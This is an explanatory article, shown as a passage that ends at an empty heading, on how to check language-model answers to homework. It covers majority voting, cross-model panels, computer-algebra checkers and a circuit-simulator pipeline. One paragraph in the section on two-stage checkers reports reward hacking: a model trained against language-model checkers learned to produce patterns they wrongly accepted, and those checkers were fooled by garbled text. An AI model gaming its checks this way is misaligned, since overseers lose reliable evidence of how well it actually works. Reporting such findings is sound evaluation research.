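There is some evidence for such leniency. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, compared GPT-4's grades with those of teaching staff on answers by GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and the staff gave the same grade less than half the time on average, and agreement ranged from about 18 to 70 percent between courses. GPT-4 used the labels "almost correct" and "mostly incorrect" far more often than the staff did and rarely called an answer wrong. Exact agreement is a strict measure, since it treats neighbouring grades as a complete mismatch. But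 rarely calling answers wrong is a serious weakness in a grader that decides which answers to accept.

### Grading against a reference

The MIT grader had the advantage of a reference solution, as did GPT-5.2 in the physics marking tests by Yeadon and colleagues. Automatic grading also makes large tests practical. Zhang and colleagues complained that GPT-4 took about a minute to answer and grade each question, but at that speed it could finish all 3,825 parts in under three days.

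The stop signal is easy to remove. The model can give one final answer before any grading, and the researchers can count only that grade. If they want to allow several attempts, they can report the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which differs from the chance that a student receives a correct answer.

The grader's leniency is harder to deal with because someone has to measure it. The critics recommended that people regrade at least a random subset of the answers. This subset must contain enough wrong answers to estimate f. If people find 60 wrong answers and the grader has passed none of them, f is probably below 5 percent, since a grader with f = 0.05 would reject all 60 only about one time in 20. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, people would have to regrade about 600 answers to find 60 wrong ones. The students' 96 answers included about 31 wrong ones, which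 was enough to cast doubt on the 0.90 but too few to measure a good grader's leniency.

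## Asking the same question many times and taking a vote

The MIT program also asked GPT-4 the same question several times, but it needed a reference solution to decide when to stop. A majority vote works without a reference solution. The user asks a model the same question many times and keeps the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, using 40 solutions per question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from that period, in which voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

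The procedure has four steps and an optional fifth:

1. Send the question several times in separate conversations, with a setting that lets the solutions vary.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution.
3. Group equal answers, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as one.
4. Keep the answer of the largest group, and break ties at random.
5. If the largest group is too small a share of the samples, withhold the answer.

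The second step can go wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes an early grading program that looked for the first letter in each reply to a multiple-choice question. It misread wordy replies so often that one model's measured accuracy was off by 26 percentage points.

Voting suits numbers, formulas and multiple-choice options. Like any comparison of final answers, it ignores the working.

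### The arithmetic

Suppose each of three samples is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, most of three answers are correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so the vote raises accuracy. For p = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the vote lowers it. More samples strengthen both effects.

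| Samples | Vote is right if p = 0.7 | Vote is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 |
| 21 | 0.974 | 0.174 |

The improvement assumes that the samples are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. The second assumption is stricter than necessary because the formula treats all wrong answers as the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that a vote can succeed even at p = 0.3 if the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. With three samples, the probability that at least two are right is 0.352. In another 36 percent of cases, the samples contain the right answer and two different wrong ones, and a random tie-break picks the right one a third of the time. This adds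 0.12, so the vote is right with probability 0.472.

The first assumption causes more trouble, because p varies from question to question. If a model with an average accuracy of 70 percent has a 70 percent chance on every question, voting over 21 samples raises its accuracy to 97 percent. If it instead always solves 70 percent of the questions and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, voting changes nothing. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that for models with openly available weights, a stable preference for one wrong answer on a given question explained essentially all of the agreement between samples on wrong answers. For the GPT-4.1 family, it explained only part.

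### ChatGPT's hints in algebra and statistics

Voting worked well in an early test on textbook problems. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 75 problems from open textbooks and used its worked solutions as hints for learners. The problems contained no figures, which ChatGPT could not yet read. Reviewers found that, on average, 32 percent of the hints had both a wrong answer and wrong steps.

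The researchers then generated ten solutions per problem. Six undergraduates checked them, grouped those with the same answer and recorded whether the largest group was right.

| Subject | Errors in single hints (%) | Errors after the vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25 | 0 |
| Intermediate algebra | 47 | 2 |
| College algebra | 27 | 2 |
| Statistics | 29 | 13 |

The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, reproduces an algebra problem to which ChatGPT gave three different answers across ten samples, seven of which were right. In statistics, however, the most frequent answer was wrong on about three of the 24 problems.

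These sets are small. College algebra had only 11 problems, so one wrong vote would be 9 percent of the set. The 2 percent must therefore be an average over the six reviewers. Pardos and Bhandari also required at least eight correct hints per topic, which excluded any topic where ChatGPT did much worse.

To find out whether the hints helped people learn, the researchers recruited adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to receive ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints or no hints. The 274 people who finished took a three-question test, practised on five problems and took the same test again. Average scores rose by 17.00 percentage points with ChatGPT's hints, 11.62 with the tutors' and 1.85 with none. The gain was significantly larger with ChatGPT's hints than with none, but the difference between ChatGPT and the tutors could be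 due to chance. The ChatGPT group also started lower, at 43.5 percent compared with 53.5 for the tutor group, so it had more room to improve.

The trial did not test voting, because Bhandari had already checked the hints by hand and removed every problem with a wrong hint. Learners therefore saw none of the errors that voting would have missed.

### The same wrong answer in every sample

ChatGPT 3.5's errors varied from one attempt to the next, but newer models often repeat the same ones. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 multiple-choice questions on mechanics and 26 on electricity and magnetism. They asked each question 100 times in separate requests and allowed only a one-letter reply. GPT-5.1 was right in 76.25 percent of the mechanics trials and 57.12 percent of the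 electricity and magnetism trials.

In mechanics, the model answered 11 of the 20 questions correctly every time and three more correctly in 98 of the 100 trials. It got three others wrong every time, choosing the same wrong option in all 100 trials on two of them. Its replies to the last three were mixed. A vote over all 100 trials would have been right on 14 to 17 questions, or 70 to 85 percent, which might be less accurate than a single reply. In electricity, the model chose the same wrong option for one question in 87 trials and never chose the right one. Deutsch and Oca later showed students two of these recurring errors to see who would notice.

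The format made the test harder, since GPT-5.1 had to read each question from an image and could not write out any working. Models also repeat errors when they can explain their answers. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) told three models to describe the picture, reason step by step and only then choose an option. The 21 questions on relative motion were not public, so the models could not have memorized them. Across 30 attempts per question, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 88.6 percent and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, 73.3 percent. GPT-5.2 reached 85 to 86 percent with reasoning on. First-year physics students averaged 61.5 percent.

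One question was about combining velocities. About 84 percent of the students got it right, and Gemini 3 Flash did in nearly every attempt, but GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option all 30 times. A vote would have given Gemini 3 Flash full marks, because it was right more than half the time on every question, but GPT-5.2 would still have gotten at least four questions wrong.

Changing the question's wording or the model's settings sometimes fixed an error that more samples would not have fixed. GPT-5.2 answered the English version of one question wrongly in 97 percent of attempts when it contained the word "comoving". When the researchers replaced that word with "attached", the model answered correctly in 80 percent. On a question about a fluid on a slope, a high reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 7 to 90 percent.

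The pattern also appears outside physics. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97 percent of the questions in an official law school admission test, and repeated their few errors in all five samples. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers. Small models were unanimous on just 35 to 45 percent of questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. For one small model, the vote corrected 98 answers but got 58 questions wrong that the first sample had right.

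### Withholding an answer when samples disagree

A user can also treat agreement as a sign of correctness and discard answers when the samples differ. In Deutsch and Oca's mechanics test, GPT-5.1 gave the same answer every time on 13 questions and was right on 11 of them. Accepting only those 13 answers would have raised accuracy from 76 to 85 percent but left seven questions unanswered.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 265,000 replies that 53 people in a graduate computing course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Each person put the same question to a model 50 times. Agreement only weakly predicted whether the most frequent answer was right, with a rank correlation of 0.20 to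 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and test.

The link between agreement and accuracy was weakest for the largest model, GPT-4.1. At least 80 percent of its samples agreed in 77 percent of the GPQA cases, but the agreed answer was wrong in 48 percent of those. Withholding its answers in the other cases would have raised its accuracy only from 48 to 52 percent. When the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was prompted to reason step by step, the same rule would have raised its accuracy from 58 to 72 percent, with 59 percent of the questions still answered.

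Some of the agreement between repeated answers came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer fell from 50 to 29 percent. The model chose D too rarely, regardless of which answer was listed there. A similar preference could explain some of the repeated letters in Deutsch and Oca's test, though they did not shuffle their options.

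The models Ding tested are now old, and the study did not include models trained to reason at length before answering. It did find that stopping as soon as the samples agreed saved money, using 60 percent fewer samples on average, and did not increase errors.

### Asking different models

Samples from one model share its weaknesses, so an alternative is to ask several models once each. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared the two approaches using a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The task was to pick one of 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written. On 30 AIME problems from 2024, a vote among the 12 solutions picked a correct answer 36.7 percent of the time, while the panel did so 56.7 percent of the time. On MATH-500, where Qwen3-235B was already strong, the figures were 95.2 and 96.6 percent.

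All four models agreed on 85 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and those unanimous answers were right 99.5 percent of the time. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9 percent of the time.

Liu gives a formula for the share of questions on which every model agrees on the same wrong answer. Agreement can never reveal these errors. Let M be the number of models, a their average accuracy and ρ the correlation between their errors. Let s be the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most common wrong answer, and let k = 1/ρ − 1. The share is then

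sᴹ × (1 − a) × [(1 − a)k + 1]/(k + 1) × … × [(1 − a)k + M − 1]/(k + M − 1)

The factors after sᴹ give the probability that all M models are wrong. For four models with a = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, all four are wrong on 7 percent of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 0.44 percent. With independent errors, these figures would be 0.16 and 0.01 percent. If ρ stays at 0.5 but wrong models nearly always give the same wrong answer (s = 0.9), all four give that answer on 4.6 percent of questions.

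Liu measured 0.4 percent on MATH-500 and 3.0 percent on GPQA. The GPQA figure may not apply to the best models, since the panel's most frequent answer was right on only 37 percent of those questions, while the best model in Chen's tests answered 85 percent of a subset of them correctly.

Chen measured shared failures among 67 models from 21 providers. Every model missed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2 percent, so no vote among them could be more than 94.8 percent accurate. Multiple-choice options hid such failures on GPQA. At least one model answered each of 130 questions with options correctly, perhaps by guessing. When Chen removed the options, which most homework also lacks, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions.

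A panel of models also needs members of similar ability. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, with one vote per model. On average, the groups did worse than their best member, by 2 percentage points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, voting across three different models beat voting across three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

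The shared errors that Kim and colleagues found among 71 models also appeared among 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options. The overlap in wrong answers on that set was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Ding found 14 GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, and the two models gave the same wrong answer to ten of them.

Disagreement between models is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, especially when one model gives the same answer every time. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) combined the variation among a model's own samples with its disagreement with other models to score uncertainty. They evaluated the score by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly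 chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On short factual questions, adding the other models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In tests with smaller models, the gain on grade-school mathematics was modest.

The second model can help check an answer without solving the problem itself. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had it read the first model's answer and measured how improbable each word was according to the second model. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, this gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the method requires word probabilities, which ordinary chatbots do not show.

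### Asking the model how sure it is

The model's own statement of confidence is the signal that takes the least compute to obtain. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement among its sampled answers. Fifty questions are too few to establish which signal is better, and the model gave a readable confidence figure on only 39 of them.

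Newer models are often confident when wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a question-answering task. The models gave 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72 percent) a confidence of about 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 a confidence below 50. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the one whose stated confidence most closely matched its actual accuracy. Two models did better than the human tester.

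An AI's stated confidence can help rank problems even when it is too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it settled only nine, or 10.3 percent. It settled 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75 percent chance, and 5 of the other 70. These were research problems, far harder than homework, and the model gave its estimates before attempting them. If the same pattern holds for homework, a student could use stated confidence to decide which answers to check first, but not to decide which ones to skip.

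## Checking formulas with computer algebra

A majority vote compares a model's answers only with one another, so it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. A computer algebra system, such as SymPy, Maxima or Mathematica, can catch such mistakes because it follows fixed rules of algebra and calculus. It manipulates formulas exactly, keeping √2 as √2 instead of rounding it to 1.414, and it can expand, factor and differentiate expressions and solve equations.

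A model can call computer algebra software while it solves a problem, or a checker can apply the software to the finished answer. Calling it while solving makes the calculations more reliable but does not check the answer, because the model still sets up the calculations. If the model sets up the wrong integral, the software evaluates it exactly but does not detect the mistake.

### Computer algebra as a tool for the solver

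Iddo Drori, who later posted and withdrew the MIT curriculum paper, ran an early test on university courses with Zhang and other colleagues. For *A neural network solves, explains, and generates university math problems* (2022), they took 25 random questions from each of six MIT mathematics courses and one at Columbia University. They added a phrase such as "write a program" or "using SymPy" to each question and gave it to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code. They ran the program that Codex wrote and took its output as the answer.

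Codex solved 71 percent of the questions this way. GPT-3, a model trained on text alone, solved 18.8 percent without writing programs. When Codex got a question wrong, the researchers added a similar solved question and its program to the prompt as an example. They kept adding examples, usually up to five, until the output was correct. This raised the result to 81 percent, which they call automatic accuracy. As in the later MIT study, the researchers used the reference answer to decide when to stop, so 71 percent is a better guide to what a student without an answer key would have got. The sample contained no questions that included images or asked for a proof.

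Gemini and the paid version of ChatGPT now use SymPy and other Python packages automatically, according to *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI*, a 2025 guide. *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (Wolfram, February 2026) announced a similar service based on the software behind Mathematica. According to the service's product page, each answer includes the exact code that produced it, so a student can see what the software calculated.

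How much a tool helps depends on the model and the problem. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) tested 15 models on 133 research-level problems, once without tools and once with SageMath, a free computer algebra system, and its documentation. Every model did better with SageMath, by 9.7 percentage points on average. Qwen 3.7-Max improved most, from 42.1 to 69.9 percent. GPT-5.5 scored highest both times and solved ten more problems with SageMath, rising from 67.7 to 75.2 percent. Kimi 2.7 made the second-most tool calls but gained only 1.5 points because it used the tools incorrectly.

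Snopov and Magai selected problems that SageMath could help with, so the gains on an ordinary problem set may be smaller. The models also processed 4.5 to 99 times as much text per problem with the tools.

Tools helped more on problems that require a long search. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 combinatorial problems, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The models could use Python and solvers, which are programs that search for values satisfying a list of conditions. With tools, the average score of six leading models rose from 44 to 72 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 18.5 to 70.5 percent. On an easier set, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 82.7 to 71.8 percent with tools.

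A model can also adopt a tool's errors. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models evaluate 300 arithmetic expressions by running code, and secretly altered the output. They scaled each number up or down by a factor of at most two and sometimes reversed its sign. Without the tool, the models were right 85.3 percent of the time. With the altered output, they gave the false number as their answer 35.5 percent of the time. The rate was 33.5 percent even on expressions they could solve by themselves. The rate varied between models, from 4.9 percent for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

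Real software rarely miscalculates, but the program it runs may be wrong. The experiment suggests that many models would not question the resulting answer either. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that running code makes the calculation exact, but the model still has to translate the question into code. A student checking such an answer should first check that the code matches the question.

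### How a checker compares two formulas

A checker that has a reference answer can compare it with the finished answer in five steps:

1. Extract the final answer from the solution, for example by looking for the box that the prompt asked for.
2. Parse the answer, which means turning the typed formula into a form that the software can calculate with.
3. Subtract the reference answer and simplify the difference. If the result is 0, report "equal".
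4. Otherwise, evaluate the difference at several values of the variables. If it is clearly not zero at even one of them, report "unequal".
5. If every value is zero to within rounding error, or the software runs out of time, report "undecided".

Step 3 would have accepted the answer P/(3√6) in the rope-tension problem from Ansari and colleagues. Multiplying its top and bottom by √6 gives the reference answer, √6P/18, so the difference between the two simplifies to 0.

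Errors can occur before any algebra takes place. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a question with two solutions, φ = 0 and φ = −m/λ. Claude Sonnet 5 found both but got no credit because it did not put them in a box. Software can also misread typed formulas that are ambiguous. For example, 1/2x can mean x/2 or 1/(2x), and e can be a variable or the number 2.718.

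The numerical test in step 4 can prove that two formulas differ but usually can't prove they are equal. The function sin(πx) is 0 at every whole number, so a checker that tried only x = 1, 2 and 3 would find no difference between sin(πx) and 0. √(x²) and x agree at every positive number but differ at x = −1, where √(x²) is 1. Random test values that include fractions and negative numbers make such false matches unlikely.

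Polynomials are an exception. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, so exact agreement at d + 1 points proves that they are the same.

### Why some comparisons remain undecided

Better software can reduce the number of undecided cases but cannot eliminate them. In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can decide, for every formula in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all values of x. These formulas contain only things that appear in a first calculus course: x, rational numbers, π and ln 2, combined by addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values.

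A modern version of the proof starts from polynomial equations with several unknowns. No procedure can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The sine function provides a link to calculus, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. For an equation P(x, y) = 0, the formula

P(x, y)² + sin²(πx) + sin²(πy)

is therefore zero exactly at the equation's whole-number solutions. Further unknowns add further sine terms.

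From this formula, one can construct another, F, that drops below 1 somewhere if and only if the equation has a solution. Since |t| − t is zero only when t is not negative, the expression |F − 1| − (F − 1) is zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. A procedure that always recognized zero could therefore determine which equations have solutions, which is impossible. Richardson's proof includes a way to do this with a single variable.

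Most homework does not run into this limit. For polynomials and fractions of polynomials, software can always decide equality by expanding both sides into a standard form. But a general checker needs a rule for undecided cases. If it treats them as wrong, it rejects more correct answers, and if it treats them as right, it accepts more wrong ones.

In *HELIOS*, Huang (2026) describes an engineering system of the same name in which a language model derives equations for a spacecraft's path and SymPy checks some of them by differentiating. SymPy may run out of time on complicated cases such as solar sails. The system then skips the check and relies on the model's derivation.

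A user also has to trust that the software's result is correct. *O-Forge* (2025) pairs a language model with Mathematica's Resolve function. Resolve can prove inequalities that contain logarithms and exponentials, but it does not output a proof that a person or another program could check.

Teachers were using computer algebra to mark formulas before language models could solve course problems. STACK, an assessment system that dates from 2004, passes a student's typed answer to the computer algebra system Maxima. The teacher chooses what to test, such as whether the answer equals the reference answer, is fully factored, or is an antiderivative of a given function.

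### Choosing what to test

A check can go wrong when it tests the wrong property. Suppose an exercise asks for an antiderivative of sin x cos x, the reference answer is sin²x/2, and a model gives −cos(2x)/4. Since cos(2x) = 1 − 2 sin²x, the model's answer equals sin²x/2 − 1/4. It is correct because it differs from the reference answer only by a constant, but a test of equality rejects it.

The answer is still correct, because antiderivatives may differ by a constant. Differentiating −cos(2x)/4 gives sin(2x)/2, which equals sin x cos x. A checker that differentiates the answer and compares the result with the original function therefore accepts both forms and needs no reference answer.

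Checking by differentiation can also accept a wrong answer. If the antiderivative must be 0 at x = 0, only sin²x/2 is right, since −cos(2x)/4 is −1/4 there. The checker has to test this condition separately. It must also look for the constant C if the exercise requires all antiderivatives.

For equations, the corresponding check is substitution. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 3) = x − 3 gives x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9, which rearranges to (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 6. At x = 6, both sides of the original equation are 3. At x = 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is −2, so 1 is not a solution of the original equation. It appeared because 2 and −2 have the same square. The checker must substitute into the original equation, because x = 1 does satisfy the squared one.

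An incomplete answer can pass a substitution check because substitution tests only the values given. For example, if a model solves x³ = x by dividing both sides by x, it gets x² = 1 and the answer x = ±1. Both values satisfy the original equation, but the division has lost the solution x = 0. To detect this, the checker has to solve the equation itself and compare the full solution set {−1, 0, 1} with the model's set {−1, 1}.

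Yin saw this error in a problem asking for the values of a parameter a that give a function a maximum of 3 on an interval. The correct answer was a = 0 or a = 2, but the model gave only a = 2, which passed a substitution check. Comparing the two solution sets in SymPy reveals the missing value.

If the software doesn't find every solution, the comparison of solution sets will be incomplete. Yin therefore recommends stating in advance which equations the guarantee covers, for example polynomial equations up to degree 4 with real coefficients.

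### How often answer checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules. They used problems from four datasets and judged the programs against GPT-4o's labels of which answers were correct. Those labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93).

More than 99 percent of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and up to 22 percent on the hardest dataset. They rejected some correct answers for using a different unit or form, such as 180 minutes instead of 3 hours. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems with more complicated answers. On a dataset of general science questions, the programs rejected more than 40 percent of correct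 answers.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and had two language models recheck them. The two models agreed that 38.5 percent were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and found only one wrong. The most common cause of false rejection was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared. The next most common causes were formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

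The 14 percent and the 38.5 percent are compatible because they have different denominators. Huang and colleagues report the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, while Xu and colleagues report the share of rejected answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 problems, and a checker rejects 14 percent of the correct answers and all the wrong ones. It rejects 112 correct and 200 wrong answers, so 36 percent of its rejections are mistakes. An answer rejected by a checker like this is worth rechecking before a student discards it.

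### Adding a language model as a second stage

To recover correct answers that the software rejects, some researchers have a language model judge all the rejected answers. Liu and colleagues did this in QFT-Bench, a set of 75 graduate and research problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. SymPy first compares the final answer with the reference. If it finds no match, Claude Opus 5 compares the two, with access to a full reference solution. The model can allow for differences that algebra alone cannot settle, such as the use of different but equivalent physical conventions.

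| Model | Accepted by SymPy (%) | Accepted after both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 72.0 |

SymPy accepted only 51 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 75 answers, and Opus 5 accepted the other 24. If Opus 5 was right about all 24, SymPy alone would have rejected about a third of the correct answers. It would also have ranked GPT-6.1 Sol well below Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem. Both stages check only the final answer, so a correct result with faulty reasoning can still pass.

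The two-stage score depends heavily on the second judge. Three physicists reviewed 60 answers from 15 models, and Opus 5 agreed with them on correctness 98 percent of the time. But going by those models' average scores, only about eight of the 60 answers would have been wrong, which is too few to measure how often Opus 5 accepts a wrong answer.

The risk follows from the design. A correct answer fails only if both stages reject it, but a wrong answer passes if either stage accepts it. Let r₁ and f₁ be the false rejection and false acceptance rates of the first stage, and r₂ and f₂ those of the second stage on the answers that reach it. The combined rates are

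r = r₁r₂ and f = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂

Adding a second stage can therefore lower r but not f. Gupta and Joshi compared a rule-based checker and a language model on MATH-500. If the rule-based checker runs first and the language model's error rates stay the same on the answers that reach it, the combined checker rejects only 1.7 percent of correct answers (0.104 × 0.162) but accepts 33.6 percent of wrong ones. With a solver that is right 80 percent of the time, an accepted answer is then correct with probability 0.92, compared with 1 for the rule-based checker alone.

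When Huang and colleagues combined a rule-based checker with a small language model, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98 percent of accepted answers were still correct.

However, checkers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text. When the researchers used some specially trained checkers to reward a model during training, the model learned to produce patterns that the checkers wrongly accepted. A checker that is accurate on ordinary answers may therefore still be fooled by a model trained to pass it.

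### A system that did worse with SymPy

A system can be unreliable even when its checker is reliable. Yin built a system in which a language model split each problem into parts and solved them, SymPy checked the results, and the model combined them into a final answer. On a set of 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model on its own solved all 20 every time.

The checking code had passed all 42 of Yin's tests, and Yin traces the failures to what the model gave the code to check. In some cases, the model split the problem wrongly, and SymPy confirmed a correct solution to the wrong part. In others, the model changed a result while combining the parts, and SymPy never checked the final answer. The model also sometimes wrote the condition for SymPy to test, and got it wrong.

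Splitting a problem creates new opportunities for error. If a problem has four parts and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right only 81 percent of the time. SymPy can make up for this only if it catches the extra errors and the model then corrects them.

Checking formulas with computer algebra sometimes caught the model's errors. In one problem, the model gave a discriminant as 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4, and corrected it after SymPy reported the error. In another, a check of the final answer caught the interval [−1, 1], which should have been [0, 1]. But in a run that tested final answers at sample values, three wrong answers passed because the samples did not include any values where the answers were wrong.

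The experiment used one model family and only 20 problems, so it does not show that computer algebra generally makes models worse. Yin, who worked alone, also designed the 42 tests. Since the model already solved every problem, no checker could have improved its score. Yin didn't measure how often SymPy raised false alarms. In the study by Snopov and Magai, where the problems were harder and each model decided when to use the software, every model improved.

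A simpler arrangement avoids the failures that Yin found. The model solves the whole problem in its usual way, and the student enters the original equation and the complete final answer into the software. This check doesn't show whether the equation describes the problem. In the fluid mechanics solution that Wasiq and colleagues describe, the model correctly integrated a wrong equation, so differentiating the answer would have reproduced that equation and missed the error.

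## Checking circuit homework with a simulator

A circuit simulator takes a list of components and their connections, sets up the equations and solves them numerically. If a language model has written a wrong equation for the right circuit, the simulator's result will usually differ from the model's. Computer algebra cannot detect this error because it starts from the equation.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, first posted in December 2025 and later revised. The system takes a circuit diagram and a question and returns a worked solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the diagram and solves the problem, and the system checks the result with ngspice, a free simulator.

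Earlier models read diagrams too poorly for such a system. In *CIRCUIT*, Skelic, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 102 circuit questions, each with five different sets of numbers. The models had trouble with the direction and orientation of components, so the researchers added netlists to many of the questions. A netlist is a text file that lists each component, its value and the points it connects. GPT-4o still answered only 48 percent of the questions correctly, and it got all five versions right for only 27 percent of the circuits. Chen and colleagues explain that the Georgia Tech group's first homework tutor avoided this difficulty by relying on text that the instructor had prepared for each problem, which took a lot of work.

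### What Gemini got wrong without help

The test problems came from an undergraduate course and covered resistor networks, amplifiers, circuits that change over time and frequency response. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66 of the 83 problems (79.52 percent) when the researchers gave it only the text and diagram of each one.

The AI got the polarity of a source wrong in six of the 17 failed problems. A voltage source has a positive and a negative terminal, and a current source has an arrow that shows which way the current flows. If a circuit has only one source, reversing it changes the sign of every voltage and current. If there are several sources, reversing one changes the sizes too. For example, a 10 V and a 4 V source in series give 14 V if they point the same way and 6 V if they oppose each other.

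Gemini also got the direction of a current wrong in five problems and the connections between components wrong in two. It made a mistake in the analysis of another five. One problem had two of these errors.

The researchers had already reworded four of the 83 problems to avoid known misreadings. In three of them, they added a sentence to specify which branch a labelled current flowed through, because Gemini almost always assigned the current to the wrong branch.

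### From the diagram to an accepted answer

The full system works as follows:

1. Gemini describes the circuit in text, including every component, connection, value and polarity. The prompt tells it to trace the path of each labelled current.
2. Image-recognition software finds the sources in the diagram and cuts out a small picture of each one.
3. Gemini reads the polarity of each source again from the small picture. If the two readings differ, the second one replaces the first.
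4. Gemini solves the problem from the corrected description.
5. Gemini also turns the description into an input file for ngspice, which simulates the circuit.
6. A program compares the two results. If they match, the system accepts Gemini's solution.
7. If they differ, Gemini solves the problem again, writes a new input file, or does both.
8. If they still differ, a person corrects the description of the circuit or comments on the solution, and Gemini tries again.

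Step 3 works because Gemini read polarities reliably when the picture showed only the source. To find the sources, Chen and colleagues trained a detector on about 3,000 circuit images. It found all 75 ordinary voltage sources and 33 of the 34 current sources in the textbook diagrams. It did poorly on dependent sources, whose output depends on a voltage or current elsewhere in the circuit. Nearly all its training images of these showed the symbol outside a circuit. For these sources, the researchers wrote a short program that looks for the symbol's diamond shape.

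### Comparing a formula with a simulation

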